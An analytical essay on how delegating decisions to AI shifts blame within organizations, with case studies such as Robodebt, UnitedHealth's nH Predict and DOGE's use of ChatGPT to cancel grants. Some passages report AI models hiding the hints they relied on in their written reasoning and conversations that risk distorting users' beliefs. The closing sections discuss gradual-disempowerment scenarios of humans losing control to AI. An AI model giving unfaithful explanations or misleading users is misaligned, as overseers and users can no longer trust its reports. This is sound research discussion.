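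The excuse is common inside companies. Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026) reports that 28% of workers blame their own mistakes on AI. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* describes colleagues who blamed errors on an AI system called Kevin. Emma Wiles, who led the experiment on AI employees, says every agent has an owner who will be held responsible for what it does. Her co-author Matthew Kropp told Fortune that an AI can't be accountable because nobody can hire it, fire it or review its performance. Both are explaining how companies ought to assign responsibility, so their comments are weak evidence of how superiors react when an employee offers the excuse.

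Surveys suggest that many companies have not decided who is responsible when an AI agent fails. In a survey by Asana, which sells software for managing work, workers blamed the user (20%), the IT team (18%) or the agent's creator (9%), while 39% said that nobody was responsible or that they didn't know who was (Startups Magazine). *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that managers in an October 2026 Wharton study were also split and unsure who should be held responsible.

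Whether others accept AI as an excuse will matter more as companies let it act without approval, because superiors have an obvious person to blame when someone approves each action. In a 2026 survey of 1,416 leaders and employees at large US companies by Wharton and the research firm GBK Collective, 67% used AI agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% let agents act autonomously (Business Wire, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, 2026).

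Uncertainty about superiors' reactions reduces the incentive to delegate but doesn't remove it. Suppose a manager thinks a superior is equally likely to halve the blame for following an AI (λ = 0.5) or to increase it by a quarter (λ = 1.25). The average λ is about 0.88, so under the break-even formula a manager who is right 80% of the time would follow an AI that is right a little more than 77% of the time. A cautious manager might still decide alone until the company states who will answer for the AI's mistakes.

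### Deciding without AI

Someone who doesn't use AI can't be blamed for trusting or ignoring it, and may also make a better impression. Reif and colleagues reported in 2025 that people judge workers who use AI to be lazier and less competent. Because this penalty doesn't depend on the AI making a mistake, it discourages open use of AI even where λ is below 1.

That advantage may not last. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for failing to use an accurate AI that would have prevented an error. If jurors come to agree, λ will fall even if they blame those who follow AI as often as before, because λ is the ratio of blame with AI to blame without it. In the brain-bleed case, 50% of jurors blamed a radiologist whose AI had made the same mistake, and 56.3% blamed one without AI. If the second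 figure rose to 73% and the first stayed the same, λ would fall from 0.89 to 0.68. Radiologists would then have a stronger reason to use AI as protection from blame.

### Estimates of λ

The evidence suggests that people who follow a bad AI keep most of the blame, and that people who wrongly override a good one receive somewhat more blame than usual. As a rough guide, if the brain-bleed figures applied to a manager choosing between two options whose failures are equally visible, the manager would expect less blame for following the AI unless at least 59% sure that it was wrong (72.9 / (72.9 + 50)). With the cancer figures, the threshold would be 55%. Both thresholds are lower than the two-thirds implied by assuming λ = 0.5, but above the 50% that would be best for the organization if both mistakes were equally harmful. Disclosing the AI's error rates would hardly change these thresholds,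 because it reduces the blame for following and for overriding by similar proportions.

| Situation | Likely λ | What researchers measured | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an AI that was wrong | About 0.9, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 1 | Rewards from students in Feier and colleagues' experiment (0.71 or 0.92, depending on the baseline), and mock jurors' verdicts (0.89 and 0.97) | That superiors react as students and jurors do. For an operator in a moral crumple zone, λ may be above 1. |
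| Overrode an AI that was right | About 1.2 to 1.3 | Mock jurors' verdicts (1.29 and 1.21), or 0.87 and 1.12 when jurors knew that half of the AI's alerts were false | That λ is close to 1 if the person recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's, which relies on comparing two experiments. |
| Used no AI | 1 by definition | The baseline share of jurors siding with the plaintiff (56.3% and 65.2%) | That this baseline blame will rise if using AI becomes standard practice. |

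## How organizations make it unclear who decided

Mock jurors blamed a radiologist who followed a faulty AI almost as much as one who had worked alone, but they knew who had made the decision. When a large organization makes a bad decision, outsiders may not be able to tell who made it. An AI system can make it even harder to tell, because its supplier and the people who configured it might also be responsible.

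### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or everyone together, but Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each official's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether that official acted knowingly and freely. Officials who excuse themselves by saying "someone else would have done it anyway" deny being a cause, those who say "nobody told me" deny acting knowingly, and those who say "I had no choice" deny acting freely.

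In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make these excuses easier. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply her argument to machine learning and list four barriers to accountability that she described. One is the problem of many hands. The others are that developers can dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies can own software without being liable for what it does. AI suppliers can use the excuse about bugs especially easily, because people expect a statistical system to be wrong some of the time.

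Dan Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) describes an accountability sink, a procedure that delivers a decision no reachable person can change or answer for. Working Library's *Unaccountability machine* illustrates it with a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff. A guest arrives and the room isn't ready, and the clerk can offer a voucher but not a room. The executive who made the cut never hears the complaint. Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it, which Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes as his "fundamental law". By this rule the clerk can't be accountable for the staffing cut, because the clerk can't change it.

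An accountability sink can arise without anyone planning it. In *Accountability Sinks*, 250bpm gives the example of a couple who agree to wash the dishes in alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other doesn't feel responsible because it isn't their turn. The rule was a sensible way to stop quarrels, but it also meant that nobody had to decide what to do about the dishes.

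### One decision in four parts

Suppose a welfare agency has 100,000 claimants, 2,000 of whom aren't entitled to the money they claim. A purchasing officer buys software that gives each claimant a risk score, and an analyst sets the score above which the software flags a claim. At this threshold, it flags 80% of the wrongful claims and 5% of the honest ones. The analyst considers the 5% acceptable because a flag will lead to a phone call.

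An operations manager doesn't have enough staff to make the calls, so flagged claims go into a queue where payment stops until the claimant sends proof. The manager has heard that the software is right about 95% of honest claimants. Finally, a caseworker has to sign each suspension. The caseworker sees the score but not the reasons for it, and has a few minutes per file.

The software flags 1,600 wrongful claims and 4,900 honest ones, so three-quarters of the people who lose their payments have done nothing wrong. Nobody decided that catching the wrongful claims justified stopping payments to honest claimants. The officer bought a tool that other people configured, the analyst was planning phone calls, the manager relied on an accurate statistic, and the caseworker followed the procedure. A claimant who calls will reach someone who can't change the threshold or the queue.

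Thompson's tests still apply here. The manager could have asked how many of the flagged claimants were honest, and the analyst could have checked what happened to them. But an investigator would need to know who was told what, and the agency may not have recorded that.

Dividing a decision reduces each person's expected blame only if the shares add up to less than the full blame. Suppose four people used to decide a quarter of the cases each, and now all four take part in every case. If each bears a quarter of the blame for each failure, each can expect as much blame as before. But if outsiders are so unsure whom to punish that each person bears only a tenth of the usual blame, the four together bear 40% of it, so λ is in effect 0.4. By the earlier formula, people who are right 80% of the time would then be safer delegating to any system that was right more than half the time. Individual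 experiments can't detect this protection, because they tell participants who was responsible.

### Human reviewers and named owners

Governments often require a person to review an algorithm's output to keep someone accountable. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes this as the default safeguard in current US policy on public-sector AI, from the White House's policy framework to state legislation, and doubts that it preserves accountability.

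Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, which people mostly cannot do. If so, requiring review can do more harm than good. An agency can answer critics of a flawed tool by saying that a human makes the final decision, which makes the tool easier to adopt. When the tool fails, the reviewer can take the blame, as in a moral crumple zone. In one of Green's examples, Detroit police blamed a wrongful arrest on poor work by investigators rather than on facial recognition software. Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, agencies show that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and submit this evidence for public approval.

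One reply is that Green's criticism applies to bad oversight, and that organizations can restore responsibility by naming an owner for each system and logging every override. In the welfare example, an owner with authority over the whole process would have had a strong reason to find out that most suspensions affected honest people. The log might also have shown that caseworkers approved almost everything. This reply is good for the owner, provided they can change the threshold or switch the system off. It is weaker for the caseworkers, who still can't check a score without seeing the reasons for it.

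Logs can also make the problem worse. If reviewers must write a justification only when they disagree, they will disagree less, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model of a burden on overrides implies. According to Green, agencies still need to test written justifications. An agency could also require reasons for a random sample of approvals. A low override rate may mean that the system is good or that reviewers have stopped reading the files. Planting a few files with known errors would help the agency tell which.

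There is little evidence yet on whether naming a human owner for each AI agent works. The need seems real, since many workers in Asana's survey named nobody as responsible for an agent's mistakes. The closest test, a 2026 experiment by Wiles and colleagues, varied whether managers thought of an AI as a tool or an employee, not whether it had an owner. It found a lower sense of responsibility among some managers, which is a reason to name an owner but doesn't show that naming one would change anyone's behaviour.

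### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but few automated systems have been investigated so thoroughly. The scheme looked for welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. It relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no earnings. Averaging turns this into A$500 every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 of income in each fortnight on benefits and to owe the government money.

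The Department of Human Services designed the scheme, and Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and inconsistent with the law. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the Department of Social Services repeatedly raised the need to change the law in early 2015. That February, Morrison signed a document mentioning that the law might need to change. The proposal that later went to cabinet didn't disclose how the scheme would use averaging, and the Commission found it misleading. Morrison has rejected the Commission's criticism of him.

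Heavy public criticism of Robodebt had begun by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted that passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day he received the report.

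The Commission held people responsible, not the computer. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes its view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, but the Commission treated this as a choice that people had made. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the Commission referred key figures for civil and criminal action and named them in a sealed chapter. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reports that it also criticized outside watchdogs, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office. Working out who had done what took 115 witnesses and more than 10,000 exhibits, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Few failures get an inquiry on that scale, and this one reported more than eight years after the first warnings.

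Financial motives explain the government's adoption of Robodebt better than fear of blame does. The scheme was meant to recover overpayments going back to 2010, and checking each person's actual fortnightly income would have taken far more staff. Officials who mainly wanted a defensible method would have been unlikely to choose one that another department said might need a new law. Fear of blame may explain more about why the scheme lasted, since stopping it would have meant admitting that many of the debts were false.

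### An insurer's prediction tool

In 2023, the families of two dead patients sued the US insurer UnitedHealth Group in a case about whether software or people decided when to stop paying for patients' care. The software, nH Predict, estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth acquired it in 2020 when it bought naviHealth. The families allege that the insurer used the tool to override doctors' judgments and wrongly refuse care to members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the public health insurance for older Americans.

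InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarizes an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that internal documents set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is accurate and the goal applied to every patient, the staff who supposedly made the decision had almost no room to depart from the prediction. If the goal applied to an average across patients, they had more room.

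UnitedHealth denies that the software decided anything, rather than blaming it. A spokesperson for Optum, the subsidiary that runs the tool, said that it is a guide for informing families and care providers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. This defence attributes the decisions to people, as Green would expect an organization to do. Whether the defence is true depends on how freely those people could depart from the tool's prediction.

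No court has yet decided that question. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories, Becker's reports. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September to name experts in support of a class action. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The same court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) had already allowed work with trial experts to continue until April 2027, so the parties may still be establishing what the tool did more than three years after the suit began.

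If the allegations are true, cost is the obvious motive, because an insurer saves money on every day of care it doesn't pay for. It would have that motive even if the tool protected nobody from blame.

### Choosing grants to cancel with ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump had just created, ran the process. Federal judge McMahon's (2026) *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* contains detailed findings about how they did it.

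NEH staff had rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then went through the grants that the staff had not connected with DEI. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer yes or no and explain why in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum, a Dutch colonial house in Albany and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra.

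The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, held the legal authority over its grants. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked Fox to spare projects whose explanations showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the NEH. Anyone who had only the letter would have thought that McDonald had decided, although he didn't control the process.

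In court, the government argued that McDonald had made the final decision and that, if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected both claims. DOGE had chosen the tool and written the question, and the government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and kept the grant. The Miami Herald quotes McMahon's conclusion that the government could not escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT". She ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them.

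The plaintiffs could prove this only because the court made the government disclose more. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After the court ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700. It had also argued in another case that DOGE only advises and is not an agency. McMahon pointed out that if that were right, the usual law for challenging agencies' decisions would not apply to DOGE. The plaintiffs could then have challenged only an official who had not made the decision, and not the people who had.

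The judgment holds the government responsible as an institution. It imposes no personal penalty on the officials, because the plaintiffs sued them only in their official capacities. In that respect it resembles the ruling that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, reports that the government appealed in July 2026 but must comply with the judgment in the meantime.

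The need for speed explains DOGE's use of ChatGPT at least as well as a wish to avoid blame does. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act quickly so that government employees could not stall, and two people could not have read more than a thousand applications in three weeks. The government tried to blame ChatGPT only after the grantees had sued. Hinterleitner and Sager would call this reactive blame avoidance, and there is no finding that Fox chose ChatGPT to have an excuse later.

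It is also unclear how many of the cancellations ChatGPT caused. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Before McDonald received the chatbot's explanations, Cavanaugh had sent him a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants, noting how much money the government could presumably take back. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with a clean slate. If most of the grants were going to be cancelled regardless, ChatGPT supplied reasons for a decision that people had largely made.

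### Layoffs attributed to AI

Employers can also blame AI for decisions in which no AI system took part. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in 2025, less than 5% of all announced cuts. Critics suspect that some of these companies cut jobs because they had hired too many people or were short of money, and they call blaming AI in such cases "AI washing". Sam Altman, who as chief executive of OpenAI had little reason to play down AI's effects, said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, though he thought others really were replacing workers.

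When Amazon cut about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025, its announcement described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. The explanation changed within days, when its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now" and were about the company's culture.

Even when a company truthfully attributes a layoff to AI, an AI rarely made the decision. Usually executives predicted that AI would let fewer people do the same work, and chose how many jobs to cut. They can be held responsible if that prediction is wrong. A company that lets software rank its employees and dismisses the bottom tenth has delegated much more, because the ranking determines who is dismissed.

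Executives have an obvious reason to blame layoffs on AI. Saying they hired too many people admits a mistake, whereas investors may see cuts attributed to AI as a sign of efficiency. Blaming AI can therefore earn executives credit as well as protect them from blame, which an ordinary scapegoat can't do. Denials that AI was involved aren't reliable either, because a company that fears public anger about automation has a reason to make them. Tallies of announced reasons don't show whether an AI system was already doing the work before the cuts, or whether the company later hired other people to do it, and both facts would be more informative than the announced reason.

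## How good an AI must be before relying on it can be defended

A manager who follows an AI's recommendation may later have to justify doing so to a superior who can't tell how accurate the AI is. The superior can more easily find out whether the system has a good reputation, whether it gave written reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether other organizations use it, and whether it has embarrassed anyone. If the answers are favourable, the manager can defend relying on the AI, even if its judgment is worse than the manager's own.

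### What makes reliance defensible

An AI system usually earns its reputation by being accurate, but not always at the task a manager gives it. A board that knows a model writes good software may trust it to value a company the board wants to buy, even if nobody has tested the model on valuing companies. People make the same mistake when they trust a famous physicist on economics.

Written reasons need only be plausible to help defend a decision. A current chatbot can write a competent case for hiring either of two applicants, so a good argument on file is weak evidence that the chatbot recommended the better applicant.

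A system can be consistent without being accurate, as it would be if it rejected every applicant whose surname began with K. Auditors have good reason to value consistency, because it makes favouritism harder, but an AI may give everyone the same answer only because its developer trained it to. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) tested whether AI models would reverse a recommendation when the circumstances gave them a legitimate reason to. It compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, and leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Some of this rigidity is deliberate, since developers don't want users to talk a model into something dangerous. A manager who says the AI would have told anyone the same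 thing may be right, but this shows only that the manager didn't influence the answer.

A system needs to be accurate only at the start, if at all, to be widely used. The first companies to adopt it have to persuade somebody that it works, but later ones can point to the companies already using it. Banks kept using the Gaussian copula even though many of their own specialists doubted it. Different AI models also share many of their errors, so agreement between companies that use different suppliers is weaker evidence than it looks.

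To be defensible, an AI has to avoid mistakes that outsiders can recognize at a glance. Suppose one hiring system makes 5 errors per 100 decisions, one of them absurd, such as recommending an applicant who died last year. Another makes 15, all of which a tired recruiter might make. The second system is probably easier to defend, even though it is less accurate. Fear of embarrassment will keep organizations from using some bad systems, but it may also lead them to reject the better of two systems.

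To meet these conditions, an AI has to be good at something and not visibly bad at the task itself. It doesn't have to be better than the person whose judgment it replaces.

### Explanations that persuade whether or not they are right

A traditional risk score gives a prediction without an argument. Park points out that a chatbot proposes an action and gives a rationale, in a form that suits a manager short of time. Park argues that decision support then becomes "delegated judgement", and that such systems are attractive even when their accuracy is imperfect.

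People are not very good at telling from an explanation whether an answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanation. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants were judging answers to test questions, but a superior who reads a file months later is unlikely to do better.

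An explanation can also leave out what determined the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints about the answers to test questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, and newer ones may mention hints more or less often. But if a manager files an explanation of this kind, the record contains reasons that neither the manager nor the AI acted on. People also rationalize their decisions, but courts have long experience of cross-examining people who do.

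Users may prefer conversations that risk misleading them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. This suggests that approval is a poor guide to accuracy. The evidence about managers is only indirect, because the risk was concentrated in personal matters such as relationships, and the study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

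Written reasons are still useful, because a reader who knows the subject may spot an error in them that a bare score would have hidden. But this requires someone competent to read them, and a superior who only checks that the file contains an explanation won't find the error.

### What accountability does to judgment

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) is the standard review of psychological research on how people decide when they expect to answer for the decision. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) summarizes its finding that accountability can improve or worsen decisions, depending on the type of accountability, the context and the task. The 1999 review identifies four things that make people feel accountable: being watched, being identifiable as the person who decided, having to give reasons, and facing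 consequences for doing badly. When an AI drafts the justification, giving reasons takes much less effort and perhaps much less thought.

Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they are not under pressure to justify what they have already said or done. If they don't know the audience's views, they have to think about what it might object to, because they can't take the easier option of saying what it wants to hear.

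Patil and colleagues use this point to criticize many experiments that favour process accountability. Participants usually didn't know what their evaluators considered a good procedure, whereas employees usually do. Having to justify their process may therefore help people think better in a laboratory but lead employees to conform to a flawed procedure.

When an employer approves an AI system, it largely tells staff which procedure it considers good. Managers who expect to be asked whether they consulted the system, and why they departed from its advice, already know that the safe answer is to have followed it. A superior could restore some useful uncertainty about which answer is safe by picking cases at random and asking the manager for the best argument against the recommendation.

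Superiors could also judge people by results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants. They forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers told some participants that only their accuracy would count. They scored others only on their process, using other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations and measures such as how often they updated their forecasts. For a hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

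The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a person gives. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering "50%" to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the people judged on accuracy scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the people judged on process 0.330. On yes-or-no questions, the gap between the accuracy and process groups is equivalent to always giving the right answer a 63% chance rather than 59%. However, explanations from the forecasters judged on process did more to improve the forecasts of people who read them.

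Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to do worse in the long run because it discourages experimentation. They call conformity "a prudent political strategy", since people who followed best practice can say that they did all they could. Nobody in the tournament had an approved AI to follow, and following one would presumably be an even easier way to conform. The participants were also volunteers with no careers at stake, and the answers to their questions were known within months.

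The advantage of judging by results doesn't hold for every task. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments, including the forecasting tournament, and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. People did better under outcome accountability in the six complex tasks and under process accountability in the three simple ones. But results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity, and the researchers classified judging job interviews as a simple task, which many recruiters would dispute. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability helped when people could reach the answer by weighing each clue separately, but not when they had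 to judge the clues together.

Judging by results can also encourage selfishness. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made investments on someone else's behalf. Those who expected to explain the outcome made more choices likely to benefit themselves at the other person's expense, while those who expected to explain their process made fewer. A company that stops accepting "the AI recommended it" as an excuse should therefore still look at how its managers decide.

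### How soon mistakes become visible

Superiors can judge by results only if they learn the results. Suppose they know that managers are right 80% of the time, and they compare this with an AI's record after n decisions. By the rough test of twice the standard error, the smallest shortfall they would notice is

2√(0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.8/√n

The table applies this to four kinds of decision, with invented numbers, over the first five years of using an AI.

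| Decision | Outcomes known after five years | Smallest noticeable shortfall | Accuracy below which superiors would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sales forecasts a week | 13,000 | 0.7 points | 79.3% |
| 20 hires a year, each clearly good or bad after two years | 60 | 10 points | 70% |
| One takeover a year, clearly good or bad after three years | 2 | Too few to tell | None |
| Rejecting job applicants | 0 | Impossible to tell | None |

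With sales forecasts, defensibility should closely follow accuracy. A manager can't defend an AI for long if the company's figures show that it is worse than the staff it replaced. The number of independent outcomes is smaller than 13,000, because one recession can spoil every forecast at once, but it is still large enough to reveal a poor system within months.

In hiring, by contrast, an AI that was right 72% of the time would make eight more mistakes per 100 hires than the managers did, and nobody could show this even after five years. The manager who introduced it might have moved to another job by then. Takeovers and strategic decisions differ so much from one another that even a long record might be weak evidence of the AI's accuracy. In these cases, people have little to judge the AI by besides its reputation, its written reasons and its popularity with other companies.

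Following an AI seems to remove only about a tenth of the blame for a failure, so a manager who is right 80% of the time would turn down an AI that they knew was right only 72% of the time. But so few outcomes are known that managers can't tell how accurate the AI is either, and they may sincerely believe it is the better judge. Poor AI could therefore spread in hiring and strategy without much cynicism, because everyone, including the people who follow it, judges it by the same superficial signs.

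Intelligence agencies have long had this problem. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, observe that politicians ask the agencies to predict events that may be unpredictable, then blame them for both missed warnings and false alarms. They think this rewards symbolic gestures more than real reform, and they want political opponents to agree on accuracy measures that both sides will trust. Companies could do something similar by breaking a strategy into smaller predictions, such as whether a competitor will enter a market within a year, and tracking how accurate they are. To learn how rejected applicants would have performed, a company could hire a few of them at random, though this would be expensive, and awkward to explain if one of them failed.

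On some tasks, AI is now accurate enough to justify relying on it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard published cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. In forecasting, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. Someone can have good reason to rely on such a system for such a task without seeking protection from blame, because its advice is at least about as good as an expert's.

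Researchers know that AI is good at diagnosis and forecasting because they can check its answers. An AI may be equally good at choosing a strategy, but that is much harder to show. Its success in medicine will make it easier for company directors to defend relying on it for strategy, whether or not it is good at that.

But such rapid progress limits how long relying on an AI can be defensible while the AI is no better than the people it would replace. If AI improves at hiring as fast as it did at forecasting, it may overtake most managers before many companies have delegated hiring to it. Rejecting a better AI because nobody would accept it as an excuse for a bad hire might then be the worse mistake.

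### The first step towards gradual disempowerment

What an AI must be able to do before people delegate to it also matters for some predictions about humanity's future. Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without this, through many separate and reasonable-looking decisions to replace human work with AI. Their argument has six parts:

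1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
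4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others more likely. Companies that no longer need workers might use their wealth to change the law, for example.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer direct what happens to them, and may not even be able to secure their own survival.

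Institutions delegate at the third step. Kulveit and colleagues expect this mainly because AI will be better or cheaper than people, or institutions will expect it to be, and because institutions that refuse will fall behind their competitors. If defensibility is enough reason to delegate, some institutions can take this step earlier. An official who expects less criticism for following an AI than for deciding alone may delegate to an AI that is slightly worse than the staff, or that nobody has compared with them. Sahoo (2026) predicts in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that each step would be "defended as rational response to technical constraints".

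If institutions wait to delegate decisions until AI makes them better than people do, decisions improve as human influence declines, and tests of AI's abilities give some warning of what will be delegated next. If they don't wait, human influence can decline while decisions get worse, and the tests give less warning.

Even if delegation starts early, permanent disempowerment may not follow soon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if, after authority has passed to AI, people also lose the practical ability to influence decisions and then every realistic way of getting it back. The paper adds that each of these steps needs its own evidence. A ministry that follows an AI's advice on planning permission has delegated, but it keeps control as long as it can notice bad decisions, overrule them and find people to do the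 job.

The later steps require much more capable AI than the first. An official can delegate a decision to a mediocre system, but such a system can't replace the workers who pay taxes or the soldiers and police who carry out orders. As long as a state depends on these people, it has to take some notice of them, because they can strike, refuse orders or vote for somebody else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence protects people as much as elections do, and that only AI that can do most human work would end it. Defensibility lowers the standard an AI must meet to be given decisions, but it hardly lowers the standard for making people unnecessary to the state.

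Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have less influence compared with AI but might still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which people become less able to meet their own needs. Early delegation to a system that is merely defensible could contribute to the relative kind, but it is hard to see how it could cause the absolute kind by itself.

### Whether competition would stop it

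A company that delegates to a bad AI should lose money to companies that don't, and economists would expect this to limit the damage. It probably will where errors are expensive and the company pays for them. But competition rewards low total costs, and AI is cheap. Suppose a wrong decision costs a company €1,000. With a person who costs €60 per decision and is right 80% of the time, the average total is €260 per decision, including mistakes. With an AI that costs €1 per decision and is right 77% of the time, the total is €231, so competition would favor the AI even though it is less accurate. The company would save money with any AI that is right more than about 74% of the time.

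This would not be a defensive decision, since the company gains from it. If the errors harm rejected applicants or claimants rather than the company, the company gains even more, and competition does not protect those people.

Governments face far less competition than companies do. A welfare claimant can't go to a rival agency, and an agency that decides badly doesn't go bankrupt. Voters can remove a government, but they judge it on many things and may never learn how good its routine decisions are. Officials also have more reason than most managers to want a defensible record. So defensibility could most easily replace accuracy in government agencies, including those with the most power over people's lives.

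### Whether scandals and resistance would reverse it

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the broader objection that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. Society slides towards disaster in these scenarios without serious opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. Fear of losing control could set off a major social conflict before AI can take over anything.

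This is a good criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as settled. Lawsuits and scandals do end some uses of automated systems. But Jedlička offers historical analogies and social theory, and doesn't count how often organizations have abandoned such systems or report what they replaced them with. Resistance also depends on people knowing they may have been wronged. Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted about three years after heavy criticism began, even though its victims had letters demanding money. An applicant whom an AI wrongly rejects usually gets a polite email and has no way of knowing about the mistake.

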